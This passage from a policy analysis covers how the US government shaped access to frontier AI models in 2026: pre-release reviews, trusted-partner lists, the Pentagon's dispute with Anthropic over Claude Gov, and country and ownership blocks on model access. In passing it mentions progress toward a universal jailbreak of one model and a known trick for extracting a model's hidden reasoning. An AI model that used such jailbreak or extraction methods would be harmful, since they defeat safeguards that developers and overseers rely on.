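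Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The disclaimer does not ban licensing, so officials can still use their powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later when it used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company left off the partner list would need another legal ground to sue.

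### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI was the first company to go through something like this process, before the agencies had finished designing it. Two parts of the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the science and technology policy office, asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Axios' source, officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

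The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, a Bloomberg figure that The Stack repeats. Park's *The Federal Gate* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". But OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), refers only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording could mean that OpenAI just sent the government a list, without needing its approval.

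OpenAI's test results gave officials some reason for caution. On ExploitBench, the Chrome exploit test, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many output tokens. However, when OpenAI tested Sol on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, the model found bugs and parts of exploits but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI rated Sol below its threshold for critical hacking ability.

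The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI put the model on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. By comparison, Anthropic took nine weeks, without a government order, to put a Mythos-class model on sale. OpenAI still objected that the process kept its best tools from developers, businesses and security teams, and said it should not become the long-term default.

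### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The June order had called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in mid-July as Gold Eagle. Within days CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). According to Quartz's summary of the report (2026), companies would need Washington's approval before bringing partners into any model launch.

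In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) describes Gold Eagle much more modestly, as a system for collecting reports of flaws, checking them and getting the worst ones fixed first. Neither the announcement nor the order lists choosing who may use a model among its tasks. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

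CNBC's account of Gold Eagle's role in approving partners relies on anonymous sources and conflicts with the public documents. There is better evidence that the government was choosing partners in some way. In June, Commerce decided which American institutions got Mythos 5 back, and Altman described customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6. The July report may have described a plan, never fully carried out, to make this selection routine.

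### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline. On 4 August the White House went over it with staff from selected technology companies and planned to share details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The June order classifies the hacking test and the threshold but does not require the framework to be kept secret, and observers had expected to see its details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

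Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose "national security risks", but that the framework doesn't clearly define either term. "National security risks" is broader than the hacking ability that the June order tells the agencies to measure. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees' access would be limited. If that limit covers the developer's staff, the review would reduce the head start that insiders usually have over the public.

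The framework leaves out open-weight models, three people familiar with it told Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption makes little sense as a safety measure, because nobody can recall open weights after their release. But open models were less capable than the best American ones, which made them a lower priority. Competition with China is another reason. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks responded to the release, "This is how you lose the AI race" (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Washington can ask American companies to wait, but it has no similar influence over Moonshot.

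In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy strengthens the biggest companies (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. OpenAI can plan a launch around rules it has seen, while a start-up building its first powerful closed model has to guess whether the rules apply and how long a review might take.

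Companies hoping to become trusted partners were in a similar position. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. A software company with early access can find flaws in its own products before attackers get the same model, and a security company can also sell that service. Without published criteria, applicants have to rely mostly on their contacts in government, which favours firms that already have lobbyists.

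### The request about British testers

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also said the reason was "Because they're American companies", and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

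Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It didn't give Mythos 5.1 to the institute, and said at the launch that only a set of US organisations could use the model while the company worked with the government on wider access. The public version, Fable 5.1, went on sale at the same time.

The request was for a delay, and the security argument for a short one is reasonable. But the institute is one of the few outside bodies able to test these models properly, and it had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief trial. If it waits until after a release, the public could be using a model whose safeguards have had one fewer independent check.

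### The position at the end of 2026

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

By then the administration had also begun a second, more public effort. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed safety commitments in September focused on independent audits and internal controls. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force.

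On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines, none of which concerns who gets a model first. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

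Anthropic's published terms suggest that by November the government had a smaller direct part in choosing customers than CNBC's July story implied. The company has three tiers of cyber access, and only the one for critical infrastructure involves a joint review with the government. The government may have more influence in private, especially over foreign partners and over the weeks before a launch.

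### Is it a licensing system?

The White House has consistently denied that it licenses models. After Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that officials had given OpenAI approval, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. OpenAI began working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the action against Anthropic, so fear of an export order can't have been its original reason for cooperating.

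Critics answer that a request isn't really voluntary when the person making it can shut down the product. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as an involuntary system of preapproval, and treats the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the left. It accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. Companies already felt some pressure in May, when Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that they saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

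The best test of whether these requests are binding would be a developer that refused one and released its model anyway. The closest case is the dispute over Fable 5 in June, but the two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused anything. The export order followed within hours, so a cautious company would probably treat the next request as an instruction, even if the White House doesn't call it one.

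The arrangement is also harder to challenge in court because it is informal. The June order cites no specific statute that would allow compulsory permits, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require them without one. But if a company agrees to a request, a judge has no permit or refusal to examine. OpenAI said it disliked the GPT-5.6 preview, but it had little to gain from suing over a two-week delay.

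Even people who want government testing have complained about the lack of rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group representing some of the leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process," according to PYMNTS.

### One party with early access

The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of how the system could go wrong. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and give it the latest models before an election, while keeping the Democratic National Committee out.

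The order's text does not clearly prevent the government from giving early access to one party's committee and not the other's. Hackers have targeted both parties, so either committee could plausibly ask for early access to protect its systems. The order does not require the government to publish the list of who gets early access, and the names of the GPT-5.6 partners weren't public. The excluded party could perhaps sue on constitutional grounds, but only if it learned that the other had been given access.

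The scheme would still need the developer's help, since the developer supplies the model and would see the recipient's name on its customer list. Some of its staff might object or talk to a journalist. The benefit could also be small, since a campaign that had GPT-5.6 for 13 days while its opponent used GPT-5.5 would probably write only slightly better advertisements. The advantage would be larger if the early model were far ahead of anything on sale, or if the partner period lasted for months, which the order allows.

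The Center's other example is more worrying because the developer would not have to cooperate. A president could delay one company's model while letting a rival launch, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. A delay of a few weeks can lose a company customers, and officials could give a classified test result as the reason. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more generally that any regulatory choke point eventually becomes a tool of political power for a later administration.

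### Remedies before Congress

The proposals differ over who could block a model, what they would have to show and when a court would get involved. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. It regards two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

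Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The draft would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The James Madison Institute prefers that the government not have the power to block models. It points to a proposal for companies to give the Commerce Department's testers access to models with significant new abilities a few weeks before release.

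| Arrangement | Who could block a model | What they would have to show | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order of June 2026 | Commerce Department | A national security risk, on evidence it did not publish | A customer sued, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later |
| Center for American Progress | The president, temporarily | A standard for Congress to set | Review of the restriction |
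| Anthropic's draft bill | The government, through a court | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court must be persuaded first |
| James Madison Institute | Nobody | Nothing | None needed |

Anthropic's draft would protect developers more than the other proposals that include a blocking power. The June jailbreak probably would not have met the draft's standard because, according to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same flaws. That may be the right result, but requiring the government to show imminent catastrophe could also stop it from acting on a serious danger it had only begun to understand. The Center's approach could let a president act faster, but with more room for abuse before a judge looked at the case.

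Any licensing law might also have to satisfy the First Amendment if courts treat a model's software or answers as protected speech. The law would then probably need to set clear standards, require quick decisions, allow prompt access to a judge, and make the government justify any refusal. The summer 2026 arrangements met at most one of these requirements, quick decisions.

A limit on blocking would have little effect on the choice of trusted partners, because officials can influence that choice without blocking anything. Preventing a case like the election example would require a separate rule, such as a duty to publish the partner list and the reasons for each choice. Some names might have to stay secret for security, but a court or a congressional committee could still see them.

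## Government-only models and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Trusted partners get a commercial model some weeks before everyone else, but government agencies also use models that are never sold to the public. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security work.

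### How Claude Gov differs from public Claude

Most of the public detail about Claude Gov comes from a lawsuit in which Anthropic had to explain the product to a judge. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these differences as undisputed facts:

| | Public Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Live safeguards | Detect harmful requests and sometimes step in | Record a risk score for each prompt but can't step in |
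| What Anthropic sees | Enough to monitor for misuse | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
| Usage policy | Full list of banned uses | Shorter list, which allows offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence |
| Changes after delivery | Anthropic can adjust filters or withdraw the model | Anthropic can't alter the model or shut it down |

Anthropic gives Claude Gov to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and its role in the deployment ends there. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider test before anyone uses it. The Pentagon's copy is therefore a little like a downloaded open-weight model, because any limit on its use that isn't trained into the model is only a contractual promise.

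The Pentagon doesn't publish its test results, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude Gov is more capable than the public version or only refuses fewer requests. They know even less about rival products. RUSI observes that while Anthropic fought the Pentagon in public, OpenAI, Google and others stayed largely quiet and sought their own national security deals.

### Terms for ordinary agencies

Civilian agencies often use commercial models, which can refuse their prompts. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using ordinary Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to unblock the agency.

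OpenAI now pre-approves public bodies for looser safeguards. Its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. From October 2026 to the end of 2028, agencies pay half price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month. An agency with 10,000 users would save $1.8 million a year on licences. State, local and tribal governments get the same offer, so about 23 million public employees are eligible.

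Every verified government body also qualifies for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier for security work. Blue's looser filters do little for advanced hacking requests, so the discount is probably worth more to most agencies. Agencies still have to apply for Daybreak Red, the higher tier, and pay the standard price for it.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

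Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet do such work reliably and that mistakes could be very serious. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. An agency may lawfully hold records on millions of people but have too few analysts to read them, while a model could read them all.

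The Pentagon's terms already included both bans when it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon's position hardened in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Around the same time, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, this was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the question raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

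Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

### The designation and OpenAI's deal

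President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47pm on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting Anthropic a server. Anthropic still had to serve the Pentagon for up to six months while the department found a replacement.

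OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth's January rule suggests that OpenAI's contract allows any lawful use. OpenAI and the Pentagon had also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Amodei had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion isn't impartial. But a safety layer built into a model could refuse a request as soon as somebody makes it, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do.

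The formal designation followed on 3 March. Michael justified it in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The next morning he sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court on 9 March. The court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In April the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation during what it called an active military conflict. The later rulings conflict on some points, but both can stand because the laws define a supply chain risk differently:

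| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever their motive |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless, because Anthropic got a hearing later |
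| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the Pentagon had it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company. Lin pointed out that officials had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before declaring it a threat. In the spring, officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company.

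These contradictions undermine the claim that officials feared sabotage. They do less to weaken the claim that the Pentagon feared depending on a supplier with its own rules, which the D.C. Circuit majority relied on. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had said it had no remote kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". They accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

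Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic claims that the March designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. Officials had set a 180-day limit for replacing Claude, which ran out at the start of September. That month, the Pentagon's technology chief said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

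On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

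### New rules for every supplier

While the case was under way, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June. It requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. It also tells agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

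The rule against disabling models addresses the danger that the appeals court took most seriously, a model that shuts down during an operation. It is much narrower than banning a supplier, and Anthropic could presumably have accepted it, since it had no means of shutting Claude Gov down. The conduct rule is more troubling, because a company could break it by criticising the administration's policy.

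The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to get the best AI to the military while ensuring responsible use. The privacy group EPIC objects that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026), the memorandum also orders an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The update could change what "lawful use" covers without any change to the contracts.

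### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The dispute was over whether a company may refuse to supply its product for particular uses.

Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him as they can a president. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, argues that decisions about war must stay with accountable officials. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor means no harm. Another supplier might also have worse reasons for its limits. For example, a company with large sales in China could forbid the use of its model in a war over Taiwan and call that a matter of principle too. Davidson and colleagues worry about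 AI-enabled coups by chief executives as well as by heads of state.

But their argument also supports Anthropic's side. When a model does the work of a thousand analysts who might have refused an order, the company that supplies it may be one of the few parties left that can object. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit if the government's lawyers decide in secret what is lawful. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google evidently agreed, since they filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting the company.

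The government has the better argument about who should direct military operations, but its argument for the penalty is weaker. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could simply not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help it switch. Cancelling one contract would not have removed Claude from the tools other contractors supply, so the Pentagon had some reason to go further, but that doesn't justify telling those contractors to cut off Anthropic in non-military work.

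### What government-only access can reveal

In the government's view, a model that only the state can use is no more suspicious than a fighter jet that only the state can fly. The warning signs would be a company able to interfere with the model, or officials using it where Congress and the courts can't see. In the supplier's view, the warning signs are the loss of any limit and the punishment of a company that tries to keep one.

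Claude Gov's existence is therefore weak evidence of a dangerous concentration of power. The government's documented advantage is exclusive permission to do certain things, not a secret lead in capability. In August 2025 Anthropic also agreed to offer Claude Gov to Congress and the courts, so the bodies that oversee the executive could have had the same tool. A model reserved for a few officials in one branch would be more worrying.

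The government's treatment of Anthropic is stronger evidence, though it is mixed. Because Anthropic refused a contract term, the government tried to damage its business well beyond its military work, but a judge stopped much of this effort and published the reasons.

The dispute also complicates Davidson and colleagues' recommendation that governments buy AI from several suppliers. Doing so protects the state from depending on one company, but it also makes any single company's refusal easy to get around. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. RUSI suggests that a shared standard on access would help companies resist pressure they now face alone. If they used it to refuse the same military uses, they would have a stronger check on the government, but also something much closer to the veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking.

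## Countries and foreign-owned companies cut off from models

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to other American suppliers. A foreign bank or government that loses access to American models has fewer alternatives, because most of the strongest models are American. AI companies themselves set the first limits by country, mainly against China. In 2026, US allies found that their access depended partly on the US government.

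### Blocking by location

OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, but until 2024 developers there could still connect their own programs to its models through its API. That June, the company warned them that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among those countries. In a statement carried by BNN Bloomberg (2024), OpenAI said it was taking "additional steps" against traffic from places it didn't support, but did not explain why.

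In *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, Lu expected the block to affect mostly developers who had built OpenAI's models into their own applications. Alibaba and Zhipu AI, two Chinese competitors, quickly posted notices inviting those developers to switch.

A location block is easy to get around. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a connection appear to come from another country, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* describes developers doing the same with proxies and servers abroad. More than a year later, RTÉ reported that some people in China were still using VPNs to reach ChatGPT and Claude. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an estimate of how many people get around its block.

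### Blocking by ownership

Chinese companies could also get round a location block legally by setting up a subsidiary in a supported country. Anthropic closed this route in September 2025 with a rule based on who owns the customer.

Anthropic's main test is whether companies based in unsupported regions own more than 50% of the customer, directly or indirectly. Suppose a Beijing company owns 80% of a Singapore firm, which owns 80% of a German one. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 64% of the German firm, so Anthropic would refuse the German firm. If both stakes were 60%, the product would be only 36%, although the Beijing company would still control both firms. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how to count such chains. But the 50% test is only one example of a broader ban on organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, so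 the German firm would probably lose access either way.

The 50% test counts only shares held by companies, so a Singapore start-up owned directly by its Chinese founders would pass it. Anthropic might still refuse the start-up under the wider control test.

Anthropic's ban on selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups took effect immediately and could apply to groups as large as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. An executive acknowledged that the ban would affect Anthropic's revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

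The two companies' rules and the US export order of June 2026 would treat the same customers very differently:

| Customer | OpenAI's location block | Anthropic's ownership rule | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer at a Canadian bank in Toronto | Can connect | Can connect | Cannot connect |
| Chinese citizen at a French-owned firm in Paris | Can connect | Can connect | Cannot connect |
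| German employee of a Beijing company's Frankfurt subsidiary | Can connect | Cannot connect | Cannot connect |

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's first reason was that the Chinese state can compel companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff want. A subsidiary abroad might therefore use Claude to build something that ends up with the military. This worry is reasonable for a company that makes drones or surveillance software, but much less convincing for a Chinese-owned toy maker in Germany. The rule treats both alike, and it would miss an intelligence service working through a front company with no Chinese owner.

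The other main reason was distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Claude's written-out reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows the steps as well as the result. Anthropic worries about copies without safeguards, and in 2025 it also objected that Chinese firms could use distillation to compete with firms in the United States and allied countries.

An ownership rule does little to stop distillers who lie about who owns them. Anthropic says that distillation often happens on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. The company therefore added a technical barrier with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Customers with new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking, which had been a publicly known way to extract that thinking. Existing accounts are exempt for now, but the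 change will apply to everyone with future models.

This barrier applies to customers of any nationality, so it addresses distillation more directly than the ownership rule does. The ownership rule still stops some firms, mostly those that obey the terms of service, because a large company with auditors can't easily run its AI research on fake accounts.

Chinese developers caught up despite both companies' rules. RTÉ reports that the absence of American products spurred the growth of Chinese ones, and by July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on at least one independent benchmark. The Chinese companies might have made as much progress without the restrictions, but their customers now have less reason to want American models back.

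### Allies ask for Mythos

Banks were among the first foreign organisations to want Mythos, because they run a lot of old software and Anthropic had given the model to large American banks. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after the announcement, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Anthropic had briefed the European Commission, which wanted European banks and companies to be able to test their defences with the model, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

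Anthropic seemed willing to give European banks access. On the day of Nagel's speech, Reuters published *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026). But later that month the White House opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access, and in mid-May European banks were still waiting. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reports that Anthropic would instead brief Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, on the threats. A briefing can help regulators judge how serious the threats are, but banks can't use it to find flaws in their own software.

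Rees, a government AI adviser, told Reuters that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access to Mythos, mainly the UK operations of American lenders. An American bank could therefore use the model in London when most of its British competitors could not.

Japan got access through its finance ministry. On 12 May its three largest banks met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Japan, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on their request for access, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Bessent also told Japan's finance minister that access would come in about two weeks. Access took about three weeks, and on 2 June the minister announced, in remarks published by Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026), that the Japanese government and some financial institutions had Mythos Preview, as agreed with the US Treasury.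 The two sides had also coordinated the timing of the announcement.

Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing that day to about 150 more organisations, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. It didn't name them, but Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a Financial Times list of their countries, which includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK, India, Japan, South Korea and at least eight in continental Europe. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

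But banks in countries with members didn't necessarily have access. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported on 16 June that no European bank had Mythos, eight weeks after the report that they would get it soon.

The difference between Japan and Europe is hard to explain by safety alone, since Japanese banks are not obviously better at protecting a model than German or French ones. Japan may have asked the right American official, or had fewer institutions to vet. Either way, a finance minister credited the US Treasury with a decision that formally belonged to a private company.

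### The G7 summit in Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the export order cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies. A Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country would be "completely illogical" (reposted by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, 2026). The official said the US was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users worldwide. A flaw in the models would be a good reason not to favour Britain, but it wouldn't explain why the order applied only to foreigners.

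Other delegates discussed exemptions with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at the summit's opening dinner. The exemptions would go to a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. If France were a partner, its government could presumably decide which French hospitals and banks got a model, but if only individual companies qualified, American officials could keep that decision.

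President Emmanuel Macron appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued on security grounds that a weakness in a European bank can also harm American banks because the two financial systems are connected (The National, 2026).

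OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the leaders that democratic governments, not companies like his, should make the rules for AI. Access was on the agenda because one democratic government had made a rule for the citizens of all the others, a problem he did not address.

The summit produced no access scheme. The leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to study the effects of frontier AI. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports talks on an American-led effort to coordinate standards. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) notes that France had kept off the agenda subjects the US would not discuss, and that the summit did not address many countries' wish to control how they use foreign digital products. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind apparently supported equitable access,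 but they couldn't grant it while the order stood.

When the Commerce Department eased the order on 26 June, only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

### From US-only to open applications

On 2 June Anthropic said that it intended future expansions of Glasswing to cover organisations in the US and overseas, "just as this one does". Three months later it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, according to its launch announcement. The Mythos 5.1 notice on the Mythos product page mentions "a small set of vetted organizations" but not the nationality condition.

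Some foreign companies may still have had indirect access. In August Anthropic began letting customers on its Enterprise plans run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests fixes. It moved the product to Mythos 5.1 in September. Customers get scan results but can't direct the model freely.

The American-only limit seems to have ended on 6 October, five weeks after the launch, when Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants for its cyber verification programme. Anthropic lists no nationality requirement for the programme, though its regional and ownership rules presumably still apply. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation from CHECK, a British government scheme. Anthropic also offers the current model, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations, and the model's page doesn't list being American as a condition. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published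 how many foreign applicants it has approved.

American officials still help review applications for the top tier, which covers attack tests on critical systems. A European central bank that wanted to test its payment system this way would have to describe the work to a company that consults a foreign government about it. Most operators of such systems need only the lowest tier, which covers defensive work and involves no such review.

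### China's draft export controls

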